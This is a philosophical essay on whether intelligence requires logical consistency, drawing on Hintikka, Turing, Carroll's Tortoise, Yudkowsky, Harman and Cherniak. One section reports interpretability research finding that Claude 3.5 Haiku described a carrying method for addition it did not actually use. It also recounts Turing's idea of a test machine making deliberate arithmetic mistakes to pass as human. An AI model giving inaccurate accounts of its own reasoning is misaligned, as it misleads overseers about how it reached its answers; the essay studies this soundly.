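# Does Intelligence Require Logical Consistency?

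## What consistency, logical omniscience and practical rationality mean

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. Logicians demand consistency of any theory they take seriously, and philosophers have often treated it as a mark of reason. For example, someone who believes that a shop is open and also that it is closed has made a mistake. Whether intelligence requires consistency is less clear. Intelligent people contradict themselves, and a correctly printed multiplication table is consistent without being intelligent.

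Part of the difficulty is that the question runs together four claims:

1. An intelligent system must make some inferences.
2. An intelligent system must hold no contradictory beliefs.
3. An intelligent system must believe everything its beliefs imply.
4. An intelligent system must act on the values it states.

Consistency, logical omniscience and practical rationality are different things, and an example from the philosopher Daniel Hoek can be extended to show this. His paper *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes a man called Joe who believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. If Joe sells eggs and a customer asks for forty, he can infer that he has enough. But if he also believes a delivery note that put the box at 150 eggs, his beliefs cannot all be true, because thirteen dozen is 156. Without the note, his beliefs may be consistent, but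 he is not logically omniscient if he has never done the multiplication and has no belief that the box holds 156 eggs. Hoek sees nothing irrational in his not having done it. Logical omniscience, in turn, would not prevent Joe from acting against the values he professes. Even if he believed every consequence of his beliefs, he could tell customers that he values honest dealing above profit and still sell the box as holding 160 eggs.

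In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, granted that thinking cannot get very far without something like reasoning. But he denied that consistency is "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He thought what mattered was how a thinker handles a conflict once it turns up, and how it learns from the mistake.

### Intelligence

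Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many situations. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at nearly the same wording by combining the features that recurred in other people's definitions. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they measure intelligence as an agent's expected performance over a very wide range of environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The agent must be able to produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal, but its internal workings do not matter. The definition therefore does not assume that an intelligent agent is consistent, although it may turn out that no agent can score well while contradicting itself.

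Someone could define intelligence as reasoning without contradiction, which would settle the question by stipulation. Legg and Hutter concede that there is hardly an objective sense in which one definition is the correct one, so nobody can rule this one out. But under this definition no human being would count as intelligent, and we would need a new word for whatever people have instead.

There is more dispute about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on knowledge and resources. Two of the rival definitions in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) do so. One defines intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, and the other as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such additions to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong".

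### Consistency, closure and explosion

Here, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps explain what its owner does. A contradiction affirms and denies the same thing, as in "the box is full and it is not full". People seldom believe one outright. More often they hold several beliefs that clash only when taken together. In another of Hoek's examples, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has not connected the two. He looks in his diary, finds Wednesday evening empty, and concludes that he is free. Any two of these three beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Checking beliefs pair by pair would therefore not guarantee consistency, and a full check takes far more work than one might expect.

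Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat may be entirely consistent if they adjust enough of their other beliefs to fit. But an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain at least one falsehood, which is the most obvious reason to avoid inconsistency.

Closure is a more general notion. Marc Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. The even numbers are closed under doubling, because doubling an even number gives an even number. A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. An agent with deductively closed beliefs is logically omniscient. It believes every consequence of its beliefs and every logical truth, since a logical truth follows from any premises or from none. Despite the name, a logically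 omniscient agent may know nothing about ordinary facts such as the weather. The closure principle that epistemologists mostly argue about is much weaker: if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. That principle applies only to people who have drawn the inference, whereas a logically omniscient agent already believes every consequence without having to infer it.

If a set of beliefs is inconsistent and closed under logical consequence, it includes every statement, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Logicians call this explosion, and the proof takes three lines. Assume both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement.

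1. P. (This is half of the assumption.)
2. P or Q. (If P is true, then at least one of P and Q is true.)
3. Q. (By line 2 one of the two is true, and by the other half of the assumption it is not P.)

The proof works for any Q. For example, "the box holds 156 eggs" and "the box does not hold 156 eggs" together entail that Paris is in Peru. As Hoek points out, an agent that combines its beliefs and believes all their consequences would therefore believe every proposition if its beliefs contained a single contradiction. It would believe that each possible action was both the best and the worst, so its beliefs would be no guide to anything.

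Joe's inconsistent beliefs about Wednesday don't lead him to believe everything. Explosion means that a contradiction logically implies every statement, but people don't draw most of the conclusions their beliefs imply. Minsky tells of a famous mathematician who, when told that one more logical step would lead his proof into paradox, replied, "Ah, but I shall not take that step." The threat of explosion therefore depends on the assumption of closure, which is that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply. Without closure, an agent can be wrong about one subject and still be sensible about another.

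### Hintikka's possible worlds

Few philosophers set out to model a mind as logically omniscient. They got the property as a by-product of a very natural way of modelling knowledge, which the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka described what an agent knows by means of possible worlds, that is, ways things might be. The agent's information rules some of them out. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that is left. (Hintikka himself worked with partial descriptions of worlds, which he called model sets. Later logicians mostly use complete worlds.)

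The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example with a woman called Zoe, a hen and a dog. Each animal may or may not be in the yard, so there are four possible worlds. In fact the hen is there and the dog is not. Zoe cannot see the yard but hears very well. The hen always clucks, and the dog never barks. The clucking rules out the two worlds without a hen. Two worlds remain, one with the dog and one without, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but does not know whether there is a dog.

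Does Zoe know that there is a hen or a dog in the yard? In the model she does, because the statement is true in both remaining worlds, and it makes no difference whether she has ever thought about it. The same goes for consequences of any difficulty. If P implies Q, then the worlds where P is true are a subset of the worlds where Q is true, as Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, put it. An agent that has ruled out every world without P has therefore ruled out every world without Q. With K for "the agent knows that" and ⊢ for "it is a theorem that", the closure rule reads:

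If ⊢ P → Q, then ⊢ KP → KQ.

The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives the rule from two principles. First, the agent knows every theorem, so if P → Q is a theorem, then K(P → Q). Second, an agent who knows both P → Q and P also knows Q, which is written K(P → Q) → (KP → KQ). Together they give KP → KQ whenever P → Q is a theorem.

Logical omniscience is absurd as a description of people. Rohit Parikh (2007) observes in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* that anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of basic truths about the whole numbers, would also know all its theorems. Bjerring and Tang note that first-year students accept those axioms without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which the axioms plausibly entail. Parikh's subtitle raises the question of what anyone learns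 from a proof if the conclusion was already in the premises and the agent already knew it.

Hoek argues that we can't weaken the model slightly to keep only the easy inferences either. Anyone who believes "P and Q" surely believes Q, which is as easy as an inference gets. But if P implies Q, then "P" and "P and Q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the model can't distinguish believing one from believing the other. On this model, then, anyone who believes P also believes "P and Q", and therefore Q, however hard it is to infer Q from P.

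Hintikka recognized the problem in the same book, writing that "he knows that q" does not follow from "he knows that p" merely because p implies q, since the person may not see the implication. His remedy was to avoid calling someone inconsistent for missing a distant consequence, because in ordinary life the word suggests irrationality or dishonesty. He instead called the consequence "defensible" given what the person knows, and its denial "indefensible". Critics replied that "indefensible" is hardly kinder to someone whose fault is limited reasoning ability.

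A more lasting repair treats Hintikka's model as an account of implicit knowledge, meaning everything an agent's information contains, whether or not the agent can extract it. Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, counts implicit knowledge as explicit only if the agent is aware of it. In their logic, an agent who is aware of a consequence can know it explicitly without being aware of the steps leading to it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) also requires awareness of every proposition the inference needs. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), Ekaterina Kubyshkina and Mattia Petrolo study ignorance and ask whether the agent grasps what a statement is about. William III of England had views on avoiding war with France but no concept of nuclear war, so they count him as ignorant even of the tautology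 that England either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France.

### What kind of idealisation?

Defenders of logical omniscience usually call it an idealisation, since every model leaves something out. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who did much to establish the possible-worlds account of belief, asked what kind of idealisation it is.

Logical omniscience might be a simplification, like the frictionless plane in physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* draws this analogy but notes that physicists later put the friction back in and get better predictions, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Stalnaker's deeper objection is that computing and reasoning make no sense for an agent that already has all the conclusions, so a model of such an agent omits much of what rationality consists in. Everyday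 cases support him. Hoek remarks that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who falls short of the ideal, and that an ideal reasoner would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on seeing it scrambled. Richmond Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, adds the case of encryption. Some standard codes are safe because nobody can factor the product of two very large primes in a feasible time, although simple arithmetic determines the factors. Logically omniscient agents could not use such codes to keep secrets from one another.

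Alternatively, omniscience might be a standard that real agents should approach as closely as they can. The use of calculators doesn't count against this reading, since people who fall short of a standard may well buy tools to help them. But it is doubtful that every step towards the standard is an improvement. Joe does not become a better reasoner in any useful sense by deriving a million useless consequences from his thirteen cartons.

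Stalnaker's own theory of belief implies closure without any idealising. As Bjerring and Tang explain it, to believe P is roughly to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true. If P cannot be true without Q, then under those conditions one is in that state only if Q is also true, so one believes Q as well. On this theory, someone who seems ignorant of a logical truth is actually ignorant about language, because they do not see which proposition a formula expresses. This is somewhat plausible for long formulas. It is less plausible for an example that Bjerring and Tang take from the philosopher Mark Jago, in which someone misses a winning strategy in chess, because the player's ignorance hardly seems to be about words.

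Thomason thinks that none of the available repairs is adequate, and that philosophers should keep the possible-worlds theory, with its known limitations, until they have something better. That is sensible advice about a theory of what information contains, but it does not help the chess player choose a move.

### The chess player's problem

Practical rationality means choosing well given one's goals, information, and limits of time and computation. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has, in one sense, all the information there is. The rules and the position determine which moves are best, so in Hintikka's model she knows which they are. In fact, neither she nor anyone else does, because there are far too many possible continuations to search. Even the programs that beat every human champion do not search them all.

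The player can pick out three or four promising moves, follow each of them some way, judge the resulting positions by experience, and play before her clock runs out. If she held out for a proof that her move was best, she would lose on time. The practically rational move may thus differ from the one an omniscient player would make with the same information, and choosing it is not a mistake about how to play. The clock may also explain why Legg and Hutter could call resource limits superfluous in a definition of intelligence, since it is already part of the environment in which the player has to succeed.

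Strict consistency is a hard standard for a chess player to meet. Suppose she believes that her rook sacrifice wins by force, but it does not. The rules settle the matter, so her belief contradicts what she knows about the rules and the position. By this standard, every such misjudgement makes a player's beliefs inconsistent, and even grandmasters misjudge positions this way. She might instead believe only that the sacrifice probably wins. But because what she knows already settles whether it wins, standard probability theory allows her to give it only a probability of 0 or 1.

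## A calculator that errs and a Tortoise that will not infer

We aren't surprised when a chess player misjudges a sacrifice, but we expect more of machines. When a pocket calculator shows a wrong sum, we assume it is broken rather than confused. It then seems natural to conclude that any computer that thinks must think logically, because it is built entirely from logic.

### The argument from logical parts

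The argument for this view starts from the fact that a computer consists of circuits that carry out simple logical operations. In February 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing, who had been designing one of the first electronic computers, described such a circuit to the London Mathematical Society. It adds one column of two binary numbers. Its three inputs are a digit from each number and the carry from the previous column, and its outputs depend only on how many of those inputs are 1.

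| Inputs that are 1 | Digit written | Digit carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A computer does everything by steps about as simple as this, and the steps don't go wrong unless the hardware fails. A chain of valid inferences is itself valid, however long it is, because if no single step leads from truths to a falsehood, the whole chain doesn't either. So a computer that starts from true information should never reach a false conclusion, let alone two conclusions that contradict each other. This is a better argument than the argument that a wall of small bricks must be small, since validity does pass from the steps to the chain.

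Edgar Allan Poe relied on a similar idea in 1836. For decades, a life-sized figure in Turkish dress had been playing chess against the public in Europe and America, apparently by clockwork. Poe had seen it in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835 (Library of America, 2018), and he was sure there was a man inside. One reason he gave in the Southern Literary Messenger was that the automaton sometimes lost. "Were the machine a pure machine this would not be the case," he wrote, because it would always win. He thought that once someone had found the principle that lets a machine play chess, extending it would let the machine win a game, and extending it further would let the machine win every game.

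Poe was right that a man was hidden in the automaton. But he was wrong that a pure machine would always win, because two such machines could play each other and could not both win. The deeper problem with his extensions is that a rule for making legal moves is easy to write down, but nobody has a usable rule for always making the best one. A machine that applies a mediocre rule without error will play mediocre chess. Poe partly saw this. He contrasted the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows from the data, and observed that in chess no move is certain and everything depends on the players' judgement. He took that as further evidence that the automaton was not a pure machine, but it shows only that a chess machine needs some way of judging.

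Minsky discusses Poe's argument in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He thinks the argument confuses how a machine works inside with how it behaves. People who build a machine on logical principles tend to expect it to behave logically, but "there is nothing to prevent us from using logical language to describe illogical reasoning".

The argument about chains of inference fails at the same point. The steps in Turing's adder are valid as steps about binary digits, but they are not inferences about what the digits represent, which may be chess positions, prices or the letters of a sentence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly, and every circuit in such a machine could work perfectly.

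The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the point about brains in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). When a customer dithers between two kinds of burger, the customer's neurons fire as efficiently as ever, and the dithering depends on that. Faultless hardware can therefore produce confused thinking, in a brain or in a computer. Neurons obey the laws of physics as strictly as transistors do, so if the argument from logical parts worked, it would also show that people are logical, which nobody concludes.

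Being a machine does not make something consistent, though an intelligent machine might still have to be consistent for some other reason.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing's 1950 paper answers a series of objections to the idea that machines could think, including the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought this objection confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine whose output has a meaning produces a false statement. The idealised machines that philosophers like to discuss never break down, so by definition they make no errors of functioning, but they may still make errors of conclusion. A machine might, for instance, draw general conclusions from limited evidence, as scientists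 do. Turing expected any such method to lead to false results occasionally, just as most English children, on the evidence available to them, decide that everybody speaks English.

The paper also contains a wrong sum. In a sample conversation for what is now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764. After about thirty seconds, the interrogator gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine taking the test would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* therefore interprets the error as part of the imitation.

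In that case the machine may have worked out the right sum and typed a different one. By Turing's definition it has still committed an error of conclusion, since what it typed is false. The definition is rather broad for present purposes, because a system's consistency depends on what it believes, which can differ from what it prints.

In the 1947 lecture, Turing had gone further and suggested that an intelligent machine has to make mistakes. He was answering an argument based on a proof that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. According to the argument, a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually decide the case. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its makers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and mathematicians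 also make blunders when they try new techniques. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, adding that several theorems state almost exactly that.

The word "almost" matters because the theorems exclude only a machine that answers every question of the relevant kind and is always right. A machine could stay infallible by not answering when it had no proof. Turing's remark follows from the theorems only if we add the premise that an intelligent system has to attempt questions for which it has no guaranteed method. This seems right for most of what we call intelligence. A chess player, for example, has to move before her clock runs out, and in 1946 Turing had written that a machine could probably play very good chess if its makers accepted the risk of "occasional serious mistakes". The dispute about mathematicians has continued since his death. According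 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Penrose argues on Platonist grounds that human error has no bearing on the matter, while Martin Davis sides with Turing.

Suppose that a machine accepts the Peano axioms and answers yes or no to every statement of arithmetic. If its answers were consistent, they would form a complete and consistent theory that a machine can generate. J. Barkley Rosser, building on Kurt Gödel's work, proved in 1936 that no such theory exists. So a machine that accepts these axioms must either leave some questions of arithmetic unanswered or contradict itself, however well its engineers build it. The contradiction need not involve the sums people care about.

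Turing suggested a reason why people so readily expect perfect reasoning from machines. Some of his readers believed that a computer could never surprise anyone. He replied that computers often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations in a hurried, slipshod way. He traced their belief to a fallacy that he thought was especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that when a mind receives a fact, all the consequences of that fact spring into it at once. This is the assumption of logical omniscience, which Turing described twelve years before Hintikka's book. He granted that it is often useful, but objected that people forget it is false and so see no merit in merely working out consequences.

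### Two calculators and 19 × 103

A machine can make an error of conclusion only if its output has a meaning, which someone has to supply. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of two calculators to ask what makes an answer wrong. Both multiply 19 by 103. One shows 1957, and the other shows 1959 because a cosmic ray has struck one of its transistors.

The second calculator's transistors obeyed the same physical laws after the cosmic ray as before, so physics alone does not tell us why its answer is an error and not merely a different answer. Nine other calculators that all show 1957 don't settle the matter, because they too are only physical objects. If a hundred calculators each err one time in ten, about ninety will agree on a typical sum, but each will sometimes be among the other ten, so none of them can serve as the standard. Yudkowsky argues that we compare each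 machine with an idealised computation, the multiplication itself, which no machine carries out with perfect reliability. The ideal is useful because we can make predictions with it. Someone who takes 1957 to be the product will be right about what most other calculators show, and also about the number of pebbles in 19 rows of 103.

On this account, a calculator is wrong when it departs from the computation we meant it to perform. *Morality as Fixed Computation*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a calculator that lacks such a standard. An ordinary calculator given 2 + 3 is built to compute the sum of 2 and 3, but this one is built to compute whatever it is about to display. Its answer is correct whether it displays 5, 7 or anything else, so it can't make a mistake, and its answers are useless for the same reason.

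We can call a calculator consistent or inconsistent only because we read its results as statements of arithmetic. Suppose the damaged machine gives 1959 for 19 × 103 and 2060 for 20 × 103. The second product should exceed the first by 103, but it exceeds it by only 101, so the two statements cannot both be true. Someone who just needed arbitrary four-digit numbers could use the same results without any problem. The calculator holds no beliefs about products, and it is inconsistent only in the way that a misprinted multiplication table is.

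A working calculator is consistent in the same borrowed sense, and it can be consistent without doing anything that resembles reasoning. In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where nobody understands how arithmetic works. Its calculators contain long lists of sums, for numbers up to one hundred, that experts have entered by hand. They return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Such a list could be free of contradictions. A wrong entry would have little effect on other answers, because nothing in the calculator draws conclusions from the entries.

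The makers' intentions matter less once a machine acts on its own answers. A robot might multiply 19 by 103 to work out how many tiles a floor needs. If it gets 1959, it brings two tiles too many, whatever anyone meant it to compute. The robot's task sets a standard that its arithmetic can fail to meet, so its mistake is more like that of a person who believes a false sum.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

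Nobody programmed a language model with the sums it can do or with a method for doing them. In *Artificial Addition*, a bystander proposes training neural networks to do arithmetic "without we, our creators, ever understanding how". Yudkowsky included the proposal as an example of dodging the problem. Neural networks have since learned arithmetic this way, and researchers have begun to work out how they do it.

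In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another in producing an answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test whether the answer changed as expected.

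The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, as if from a table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

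The model gets the sum right but wrongly describes how it did this calculation. It probably learned the two skills separately, picking up how to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and how to add by whatever means reduced its errors in training. People are often in a similar position, since most people who catch a ball could not say how they judged its path. In its summary of the research, Anthropic raised the broader question of whether the steps a model writes out are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

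Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe even the successes as simplifications. Still, the case fits Minsky's diagnosis very well. The chips that run the model are as reliable as any calculator's, but the model adds by combining estimation and lookup. Nobody could have predicted this method, or the model's mistaken account of it, from the logic of the chips.

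### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Whatever its method, the model gets from the two numbers to the sum. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, a logician as well as the author of the *Alice* books, published a dialogue about someone who has everything needed for a conclusion and never gets there. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes his example from the first proposition of Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
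- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who would not yet have to accept Z. The first grants that Z must be true if A and B are, but doubts A and B. The second accepts A and B, but does not accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles thinks both should give up Euclid and take up football. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

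Achilles asks it to accept the connection as well, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes it in his notebook:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Now, says Achilles, the Tortoise must accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is a further hypothetical statement, and that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles has to add it:

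- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D but still does not accept Z. Achilles replies that logic would now take the Tortoise by the throat and force it to accept Z. The Tortoise answers that whatever logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles writes E in the notebook. E states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says several million more are to come.

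The series never ends. To license the step to Z, Achilles adds a premise saying that the premises so far are enough, but the step from the longer list to Z is a new one that also lacks a licence. C is (A ∧ B) → Z, D is (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z, and so on. The additions are also unnecessary, since Z already followed from A and B. Hofstadter, who reprinted the dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, observed that whatever Achilles treats as a rule of inference, the Tortoise "flattens into a mere string of the system".

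According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a response to Carroll's Tortoise dialogue during his lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to a paradox he published the year before. Many philosophers have responded to the dialogue since.

Hintikka's model of knowledge cannot represent the Tortoise, because in that model anyone who knows A and B also knows Z. Complaints about logical omniscience usually concern remote consequences such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but the Tortoise misses a consequence one step away. It is still consistent, because it accepts A, B, C, D and E, which could all be true together, and does not deny Z. It could continue for several million more steps and remain consistent without learning anything about the triangle.

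### A disposition to infer

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, argues that the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", something that happens in a mind rather than something the mind stores. The Tortoise can't be missing a belief, because Achilles supplies every belief he can think of. The missing dynamic makes a mind that believes X and "if X then Y" also believe Y. A rock has no such dynamic, so it will never infer anything, however many premises one recites to it. Writing the dynamic down doesn't help, because the written rule does nothing by itself. A mind, as Yudkowsky puts it, has to be "created already in motion". In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch had drawn a similar moral from the dialogue, writing that learning to infer is learning to do something.

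A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the regress starts again, because a mind that needs a dynamic to get from premises to conclusions would need another dynamic telling it to run the first, and so on without end. This would follow if a dynamic were an instruction that someone had to read and obey. But a dynamic is just the mind's moving from one state to another under certain conditions. A mind disposed to infer does so without being instructed to, just as a stone falls without being instructed to.

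Formal logic depends on the same distinction. A system with axioms but no rules of inference can prove only its axioms. Natural deduction systems have rules but no axioms, and they can prove every truth of elementary logic. So rules can largely replace premises, but a system needs some rules from the start.

Lindsey and colleagues observed something like such a disposition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and features that stand for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer. The prompt did not mention Texas or state a rule for getting from a city to its state. Training had left the model disposed to take that step.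 One could add the rule to the prompt, but that would help only a model already disposed to follow rules in prompts.

Such dispositions are patchy in people. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that one can know that *aqua* is Latin for water, see the word "aqueduct" many times, and never connect the two. Joe likewise fails to put his beliefs about Wednesday together, and the Tortoise is an extreme case of this common failure.

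### Minds that no argument can reach

If inference depends on dispositions that no argument can supply, then no argument will convince every possible mind. Yudkowsky says this about morality, where many people find it disturbing, but he means it to hold for mathematics and science too. A mind could lack modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and P to Q, and mathematical proofs would have no effect on it. Another mind could expect an event to be less likely the more often it has happened. If someone pointed out that this way of thinking had always failed, the mind would take that as a reason for confidence.

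In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an urn contains ten balls, and a mind assumes that each ball had a 1/4 probability of being red, independently of the others. It draws three balls, and all three are red. Because it assumes the balls are independent, it learns nothing about the fourth from the first three, and it still gives red a probability of 1/4 on the next draw. That is correct if the urn was filled this way. But if the mind made the same kind of assumption about everything it encountered, it would never learn from experience, even though its probabilities would be consistent and obey all the laws of probability.

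People who call a proof compelling may mean that it would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, not that it would convince a rock. But that claim is empty if we count a mind as sane only when the proof convinces it. One could defend any opinion that way, including the opinion that ice cream is delicious.

A better answer is that a mind generally needs to make inferences to reach its goals. Someone who doesn't want to die, knows that a drink will kill them, and concludes that they should drink it will die if they act on that conclusion. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many situations, a system that never draws conclusions from what it knows will have very little of it, except perhaps where a fixed set of reactions is enough. This is the best reason to think that an intelligent system must make some inferences, but because the reason is practical, it doesn't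 extend to every inference. As Upton Sinclair observed, it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He may reach his goals more easily if he never draws that conclusion.

### Harman on implication and inference

Even someone who is eager to infer can't learn from logic alone what to believe next, as the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986). Logic is about implication, which holds between statements when the truth of some guarantees the truth of another. Inference is a change in a person's beliefs, which may mean giving some up, and logic contains no rule for making such changes. P and "if P then Q" imply Q, but it doesn't follow that someone who believes the first two should go on to believe Q.

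In Harman's example, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks and sees none. Her original belief, together with her belief that she is looking in the cupboard, implies that she sees a box, but it would be absurd for her to conclude that she does. She should give up her original belief instead. Her beliefs are also inconsistent for the moment, so by explosion they imply that the moon is made of cheese, and she should not conclude that either.

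Achilles misses this distinction when he tells the Tortoise that it must accept Z. Logic shows only that A and B cannot both be true while Z is false. A reader who had measured the triangle and found the sides unequal would have good reason to doubt B. The Tortoise has no evidence against Z and is considering whether Z is true, so it ought to draw the conclusion. That "ought" comes from an ordinary standard of good thinking, which the Tortoise could not have found by adding more lines of logic to the notebook.

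Yudkowsky's dynamic therefore needs some restraint. In Mary's case, a mind that added Y every time it believed X and "if X then Y" would conclude that she sees Cheerios. It would also have no reason to stop adding beliefs. In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, Minsky notes that a logical system without a goal will produce pointless truths forever, such as "If 4 is 5, then pigs can fly". He thinks people seldom solve problems by logic, but come up with ideas in other ways and then use logic to test and tidy them. He compares logic to grammar, which we can use to check whether a sentence is properly formed but not to decide what to say.

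A calculator follows the rules of multiplication without accepting them, since it has no beliefs, while the Tortoise accepts a rule each time Achilles writes it down but never follows it. Thinking requires a system to follow some rules, even if it can't state them correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could not state the rules it used to add 36 and 59. But thinking can't require a system to follow every rule of logic wherever the rule applies, because such a system would never finish drawing conclusions from its first belief.

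## A person with more beliefs than can be checked for contradictions

A careful person who reviews their beliefs now and then and gives up any that clash may still hold contradictory ones, even though avoiding contradictions sounds much easier than believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Three beliefs, or hundreds, can be contradictory as a group even if no two of them clash, and the number of groups grows so fast that a complete check can take longer than anyone has.

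### A truth table for 138 statements

The simplest check for contradictions is a truth table, which lists every way some statements could be true or false. Suppose a man believes that the dam above his house will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that the dam will not break. His beliefs involve two simple statements, "it is raining" and "the dam will break", so the table has four lines.

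| Is it raining? | Will the dam break? | "If it rains, the dam will break" | "It is raining" | "The dam will not break" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | False |
| No | No | True | False | True |

No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

Each additional simple statement doubles the number of lines in a truth table. In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that in twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, the computer could not finish checking the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

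Cherniak's arithmetic is correct. A table for 138 statements has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A proton is about 1.7 × 10^-15 metres across, and light crosses it in about 5.7 × 10^-24 seconds. At one line per crossing, the whole table would take about 2 × 10^18 seconds, which is more than 60 billion years. Cosmologists now put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years, so 136 statements would be enough to make Cherniak's point. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements in the same time.

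Cherniak's phrase "logically independent" needs care. Logically independent beliefs cannot contradict one another, because any combination of truth and falsity among them is possible. The relevant number is how many independent simple statements a person's beliefs are about, and most people could write down 138 of those in an afternoon.

### What complexity theory adds

Truth tables are a poor method of checking for contradictions, so their slowness doesn't prove that checking has to be slow. If the man below the dam also had beliefs about 136 other matters, he could still find his contradiction in four lines by looking only at his three beliefs about the dam. He could ignore the rest because adding beliefs never makes an inconsistent set consistent.

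Complexity theory studies how much time and memory any method would need to solve a problem. Theorists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that took n³ steps for n statements would need about 2.6 million steps for 138 of them, which a phone could do in a moment. The class P contains the problems that a fast method can solve. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is fast to verify, whether or not it is fast to find. Consistency belongs to NP, at least for beliefs simple enough for a truth table. If someone shows you a line of the table on which all your beliefs are true, you can confirm it quickly, but finding one yourself may take a long time.

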